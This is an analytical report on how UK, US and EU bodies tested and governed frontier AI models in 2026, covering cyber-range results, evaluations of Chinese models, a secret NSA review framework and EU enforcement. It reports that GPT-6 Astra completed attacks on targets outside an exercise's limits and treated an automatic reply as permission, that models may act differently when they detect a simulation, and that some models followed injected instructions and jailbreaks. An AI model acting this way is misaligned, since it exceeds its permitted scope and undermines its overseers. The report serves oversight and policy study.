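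The institute published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and that a technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the same exact method, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

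The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute listed many reasons for caution. The models had no active safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the attack. The testers had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold in a network than of whether it can get one. The institute plans to test the two starting positions separately.

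Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The simulation had no security team, which is little reassurance to a company that has old, unpatched computers and no security team of its own.

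### When a model goes beyond its task

In the tests described so far, evaluators told the model to attack. In September 2026 the British institute published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a security exercise. The test ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one against simulated targets outside the exercise 29.2% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. After the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

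The result is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor might have said no. But companies also let AI agents work for hours without a supervisor, so it is fairly reasonable to test how a model responds to a vague automatic reply.

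The institute considered simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it expects to be watched. The percentages therefore don't measure how often the model would attack real software. The institute judged only that such behaviour was possible outside a simulation, based on its review of the transcripts and earlier incidents.

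The institute had designed the test using information from earlier incidents. This is a sensible way to look for known problems, but the institute admitted that the method does not reveal failures that no previous model has shown.

AISI reported that in an earlier test, some of the models' activity had effects outside the test environment. That test, in July 2026, compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI published an incident report and, on 1 October, described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It ran the Zero Energy tests with no internet connection.

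Isolating a dangerous test from outside networks makes it safer but can make it less realistic. Real networks connect to the outside world, so closed connections give a model one more clue that it is in a simulation. The institutes will have to accept some loss of realism, because an attack that escaped from a test would cause the harm the testing is meant to prevent.

### Chinese models and the choice of comparison

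The US institute does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because it can download the weights itself. It tested GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers rather than the developer's own service, so the Chinese company could not refuse the tests or watch them. The disadvantage is that the institute normally gets the weights only when everyone else does.

The institute's first large evaluation of this kind appeared in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that the institute built with universities and other agencies.

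NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had slipped into their work.

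Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests found security weaknesses in three models from one company but covered no other foreign developer, so his conclusion was broader than the evidence.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. GPT-5 is a reasonable reference for judging which country has the strongest model. But a company that wants to run a model on its own computers cannot use GPT-5 and would learn more from a comparison with gpt-oss, whose weights are open. In the price comparison, one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. That comparison used only one model out of four, and a different choice might have given a different answer.

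The institute better explained its choice of models for cost comparison in its next DeepSeek evaluation, published in May 2026. To compare the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Its publication of this result suggests that it does not always choose comparisons to favor American companies.

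DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but the institute placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The institute said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

To reach a single figure, the institute borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model completes the task is

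p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The institute estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time (odds of 1 to 1), Opus 4.6 would have odds of about 3 to 1, a success rate of roughly 75%, and GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

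The eight-month figure combines results that varied widely by subject. V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and roughly level in science, but it scored lower in abstract reasoning (46% against 63%), on a private programming test (44% against 60%) and on capture-the-flag challenges (32% against 46%). The institute weighted the five subjects equally, so a different set of subjects would have changed the figure.

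DeepSeek may have trained its model on material resembling well-known public tests, which could explain the disagreement and fits the low scores on unpublished tests. But V4 Pro also did badly on the capture-the-flag challenges, which are public, so it may have been weaker at long practical tasks. The institute estimated the capture-the-flag score from a subset of the challenges.

The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 had similar strengths and covered safeguards in more detail. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when testers gave it practical tasks in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its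 refusals, so tests that use only prompts give a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it.

In what appears to be the latest American assessment of a particular model, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

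The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the most capable models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a public test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But the institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this one benchmark, so the margin of error was larger than for other models.

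Results can differ between two reports from the same testers. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the US institute's report of 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. A change in the setup or the scoring could explain the difference. The standard error covers only random variation between runs, so it understates the uncertainty in comparing scores across reports. In December 2025, NIST enlarged a set of questions about Chinese censorship and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

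### Results that the public does not see

In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the US institute to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times. The institute continued to test models internally. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, perhaps because both models are Chinese. In August members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

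Secrecy can keep dangerous details from attackers and give a developer time to fix a flaw. But the institutes have published scores, methods and limitations without giving attackers instructions. When they withhold this information, nobody outside government can check whether the testers chose a fair comparison or ran enough attempts.

Since September 2025, the US institute's main published assessments have been of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The public therefore knows much more about the weaknesses of these Chinese models, whose developers never agreed to testing, than about what the institute found in models from the companies that did agree. Independent results on American models come largely from the British institute.

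The US institute still publishes work on methods. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps an attacker. Outside experts can now advise the institute on how to make these measurements, but they might not learn the results.

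## Executive Order 14409 and classified testing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the government was starting to carry it out when officials told the US institute to stop publishing assessments. The order created a second system of government testing alongside the institute's. Its main tool is a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the leading role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

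### The procedure

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments were the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

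The departments also had to design a framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later. Breaking Defense (2026) described the period as running until public release, but the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) gives the sequence as government first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. The order sets no minimum for any stage, so unless the framework is stricter, a developer could give the government access for two days and release the model to the public the day after the partners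 received it. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days for the government's review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner, but it gives a purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help accessing cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Defenders who receive a model early can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have access to it. Anthropic had already tried this with its first, restricted release of Mythos.

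| Task | Who does it | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Determine what counts as a covered model | Director of the NSA, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department | None listed |
| Offer a model for up to 30 days | The developer, if it chooses | None listed |
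| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government | None listed |

The order does not mention the US institute. The director of NIST advises on the benchmark and the framework, and since July he has also been the institute's acting director, so its staff may have some influence through him. The order covers only cyber capabilities. The institute's unclassified tests and its work on chemical and biological risks continue under its own agreements with developers.

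### How voluntary the review is

The NSA must build and maintain its benchmark whether or not developers take part. Breaking Defense argues that developers therefore can't opt out of the agency's oversight. But the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, so if a developer declines to take part, the agency may have to wait until the model comes out.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This protection for developers is narrow because it only limits how officials may read section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls the Commerce Department used to block two Anthropic models in 2026. A developer that skips the voluntary review could still be subject to those powers.

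The Next Web calls the combination of a secret threshold and a 30-day preview a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly challenge. This is plausible, since few companies would want to annoy a government that might later restrict their product. To prove it, critics would need to find a developer that refused the review and then had trouble releasing its model.

### The unpublished framework

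On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of models' offensive cyber abilities.

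Officials went over the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House announced no agreements afterwards. Three people told Axios, for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies. American allies would therefore have to guess how the review worked.

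The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House that month to release it. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They wanted the government to share "the parameters of the process", which it could do without publishing the test questions.

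Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts some kinds from release. It sent its request, *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed the request to four categories of records, including the text of the framework and the documents identifying trusted partners.

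On 30 October the government refused to release any records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that this came despite a September agreement with the group. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, and it listed each with its reasons for withholding it.

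The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for privileged communications, which covers legal advice and internal deliberation. Deliberation is a weak reason to withhold a finished document that officials had already discussed with companies. The national security claim is harder for an outsider to judge. But TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quotes a White House spokesperson defending the secrecy by arguing that the government need not broadcast material just because it is unclassified. That argument fits poorly with the later claim that no part of any record could be released, although the spokesperson may have had other documents in mind.

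Another 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The oldest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government withheld these records partly because the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. The index therefore shows that at least some trusted partners are customers whose names the developers gave to the government.

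The last record is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which the government cited as its record on the framework's legal authority. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the framework has no legal authority. Officials probably need no special law to accept a model a company offers them, but they might need one to stop the company from giving its model to a customer. The word "cleared" suggests that they can at least withhold approval. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

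### What the institute may still publish

The June halt covered the institute's model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, links the halt to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

The official reason for not publishing, that the order had to be carried out first, has become weaker with time. The framework was complete by August, when Congress began asking questions, but the Associated Press found in November that publication had not resumed. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. Officials may have good reason to withhold scores on the NSA's benchmark, because a foreign government could use them to work out what the United States considers dangerous. But the institute's earlier reports relied largely on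 unclassified tests, and the order does not require it to keep those results secret.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance with ten key practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take actions nobody requested. The National Law Review ran a detailed summary by two lawyers, one of whom belongs to a task force of NIST's AI consortium.

The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around the limits its operator has set. The AI is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server to finish its own task has caused a control incident. The agencies do not count cases in which an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, because an adversary gave the instruction.

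In the British test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automatic reply as permission to attack. The same behavior on a real network would be a harder case. The attack would probably count as uninstructed, because the operator had not directed the model to attack anything outside the exercise, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting it could argue that the reply was an instruction.

The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security. Developers should therefore attack their own monitoring systems in tests, and treat what a model writes as a possible attempt to break the monitor. After an incident, they should pause similar agents and have both people and models from a different family check the facts. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions.

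Incidents during training need particular care because a repair could reward the behaviour that caused the problem or teach the model to hide it better. The agencies want developers to design the recovery to avoid both.

Developers who follow the guidance will also report incidents and near misses to the institute and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports are voluntary and are in addition to any the law requires. They could give the institute information that its own tests miss, but the public will not necessarily see them.

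According to the National Law Review, the practices will probably become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could affect insurance, contracts and lawsuits. Guidance may therefore have more legal effect than the institute's test results, but it cannot replace them for a buyer. A hospital choosing between two AI agents can learn from the practices how a careful developer behaves, but not which agent is more likely to break into someone else's network.

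### The White House and the institute's independence

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. The sourcing is thin, but Reuters had reported in October that some of the institute's officials were moving to the White House.

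Critics fear that the administration could politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

The institute was never independent of the administration, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It answers to a Commerce Secretary whom the president appoints, and officials had already removed one director after four days. The change matters because people near the president could now learn of an unwelcome result earlier and ask for changes before anyone else sees it. Because the arrangement is informal, such requests might leave no record. Representative Obernolte's bill would also bring the institute closer to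 the White House, but openly, by letting the director send assessments to the National Security Council.

The defenders also argue, reasonably, that an institute that cannot order a developer to do anything needs powerful readers. The British institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government broke up that department in July 2026, and it is now in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. It has still published results that embarrassed developers, so a tester can evidently work near the centre of government without being silenced. The American institute is in a worse position because it moved closer to the White House after officials had stopped its assessments. If someone softened a finding now, outsiders would have no published report to check.

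The administration has also created a body for AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is another appointee. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that with these choices the administration presents model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

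The force includes more than security officials. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that one vice chair is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. The force first met in late October, and its tasks include considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, which gives consumer protection some place in its work. But Toh's complaint about secrecy still applies, because liability cases depend on evidence that people outside the government can use.

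### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, objects to the NSA's double role. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Outsiders can't check the result, so an error might go unnoticed.

The objection depends partly on how one reads a loosely written sentence in the order. The order tells the departments to determine the threshold, then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The phrase could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Liu assumes both, which is a natural reading because the order names nobody else to decide on individual models. The unpublished framework may settle the question.

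Liu's claim that no party has the technical expertise to catch errors is less convincing. CISA helps build the benchmark, NIST advises on it, and the NSA must consult CISA's director before making a determination. But neither agency can overrule the NSA, and all three answer to the same president, so the order provides expert advice without an independent check.

If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, a participating developer may lose a few weeks. If it misses a dangerous one, the model may reach the public without the review or the early warning to defenders. Developers have much less reason to point out the second error than the first, which is one reason to have someone else check the NSA's judgement. Another is that the NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its intelligence work, so a model that is good at hacking may be useful to the agency as well as dangerous.

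Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu admits that adding another assessor would take time and money.

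The plan would make the tests more reliable, since a second laboratory could find a faulty benchmark or a badly configured model, but it would do less to make them independent. The department that contains the NSA would appoint the assessors, and it already pays for much of their work. They might readily correct the NSA's technical mistakes but hesitate to tell an important customer that its whole approach was wrong. Unless they could report to Congress or publish an unclassified summary, the public would also have to trust the assessors.

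Liu's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A regional power company that was refused early access could then see whether it met the criteria, and a security firm could see why a rival got access. General criteria would not reveal who is on the confidential customer lists that the government says it is protecting.

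The administration has put more effort into checks that companies arrange for themselves. On 29 September it announced a voluntary accord with major AI companies on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Its task force met the signatories again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then.

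The auditors could examine subjects that the NSA's cyber benchmark leaves out, including whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. But each company hires its own auditor, and Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing is supposed to play if companies also set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. The White House statement about the December meeting, as CNA reported it, set deadlines for the companies but gave the institute no role in checking compliance.

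## The EU AI Office, which can both evaluate and fine

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office belongs to a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by a decision of January 2024, and references to the office in the AI Act count as references to the Commission. The people who test a model therefore work for the same institution as the officials who can fine its developer, as they do at the American road-safety agency. The Commission's powers over the most capable models took effect on 2 August 2026, so by December there were four months of evidence on how developers respond to a tester that can punish them.

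### Which models pose a systemic risk

The AI Act covers general-purpose models and puts heavier duties on those "with systemic risk", whose unusual capabilities could do widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission says only a handful of companies develop such models.

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that does. The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

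C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations and escapes the presumption. With 20 trillion tokens it takes about 1.2 × 10^25 and falls under it.

Those two models might be almost equally dangerous. The threshold measures the computing power used in training, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. To allow for errors, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold and lets a provider above it try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold, according to its overview *General purpose AI obligations under AI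 Act*.

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure the models and the computers that hold them.

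The developer therefore evaluates its own model first, and the office checks its work. The Act requires no licence for these models and no government test before release. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From a request for documents to a fine

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion sells a model in the EU, and officials suspect that its safeguards against cyber misuse are weak.

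The AI Office would probably start by requesting information under Article 91, which lets the Commission ask for the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Before sending the request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and it must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

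If the documents do not settle the matter, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it does not suspect a breach. Refusing access can lead to a fine.

The Commission set out the kinds of access it can request in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which it adopted two weeks before its powers began. It may ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the test. In a case like GPT-5.5's, the Commission could demand access to the final safeguards, at least after the model went on sale.

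The Commission can next order our developer to make changes, although Article 93 calls this a request. It can tell the developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Oddly, the article does not require an evaluation before these last and harshest measures, only that they be necessary and appropriate. A developer would surely ask a court to interpret those words more strictly. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

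The developer can avoid an order by offering to fix the problem. The Commission may then make the developer's promises binding and close the case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to competition law, where companies settle investigations without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Article 93 does not include this power, so a developer might argue that the Commission gave itself a power the Act does not grant.

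Finally, the Commission can fine the developer. Article 101 lists four grounds: breaking the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. For a worldwide turnover of T in the previous financial year,

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

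Our developer's ceiling is €300 million, because 3% of its €10 billion turnover is more than €15 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies and can be harsh. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15% of a year's sales. The calculation uses the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If our developer's sales have since doubled, the ceiling is only 1.5% of its current turnover.

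Lawfare gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but the current text of Article 101 has no such tier. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to cooperate, because under a 1% limit the maximum fine for refusing an evaluation would be a third of the maximum for the violation that the evaluation might uncover.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to act, and each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

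### Staff, advisers and outside evaluators

The office needs enough staff to use these powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports 40 people working on AI safety. The two may have counted different groups. Either way, the team is much smaller than the British institute's, and it also has to read what providers submit, judge whether it meets the Act and prepare cases that would hold up in court.

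The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission has appointed for renewable two-year terms, according to its page *AI Scientific Panel*. Most of them work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models, and it can get the office's attention in two ways. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work. Under Article 90, it can also issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) require a simple majority of members for an alert, which is 31 experts when the panel is full. The Commission decides what to do next, though it would find a formal warning from a majority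 of its own experts awkward to ignore.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or from a standing list, to evaluate a model. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Experts without such ties may be hard to find, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them learned by working with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The rule doesn't ban such ties, which is probably sensible in so small a field.

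Developers also hire outside evaluators. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate and red-team them, but it does not mention outsiders. The expectation that developers use external evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which allows exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has nevertheless said that the Act itself obliges these developers to use external experts. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

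### Writing a code and running a consortium

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in detail how a provider can meet its duties under the Act. As with NIST's consortium, a public body brought together a large group of outsiders, in this case about a thousand people and organizations, including developers, academics and campaigners. They commented on drafts written by thirteen independent experts, who were the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The experts published three drafts, followed by the final text in July 2025. The Commission and the member states approved it as an adequate way to comply.

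| | Code of Practice | NIST AI consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Turn legal duties into practical commitments | Develop measurement methods |
| What participants gave | Comments and arguments | Staff, expertise, sometimes models |
| Who settled the text | Independent experts, subject to the Commission's approval | NIST |
| Drafts | Published | Mostly unpublished |
| What a signature does | Gives a provider a recognized way to show that it obeys the law | Commits a member to joint research |

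A provider that signs the code may use it to show that it meets Article 55, until European standards bodies finish a formal standard. One that does not sign has the same duties and must convince the Commission by other means that it meets them. Signing does not protect a provider from an evaluation or a fine, but the Commission must take the provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

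Because the code's wording can cost or save a company money, people fought over it in a way that nobody has publicly fought over a NIST benchmark. The third draft was public, so seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act could object to it. They protested that it made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

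Because independent experts drafted the code, companies could not write their own rules, but they could still lobby the experts. Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired two of the working groups, now sit on the scientific panel. They know the code better than almost anyone, but they may be slow to tell the Commission if their own chapters are failing.

A consortium would be a poor way to write binding rules, since its members would be drafting their own obligations. But the people who drafted the code had to describe good evaluation without running experiments together, so even with a thousand commenters they could not find out why two laboratories get different scores from the same model. Providers following the code have to use state-of-the-art methods, which someone else still has to develop.

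### The first four months of enforcement

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls the Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August, "significant". The Commission first used them on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

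The safety requests went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out others because it had been in very close dialogue with them for months (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Separate copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

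It is not entirely clear whether these first requests were fully binding. Under Article 91, a provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Virkkunen described the requests as binding, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). But Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives false or misleading answers. The Commission must adopt a formal decision before it can punish a failure to reply. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after a second request. It seems that the companies had a legal duty to reply, but that the Commission had not yet taken the step that would let it easily punish a refusal.

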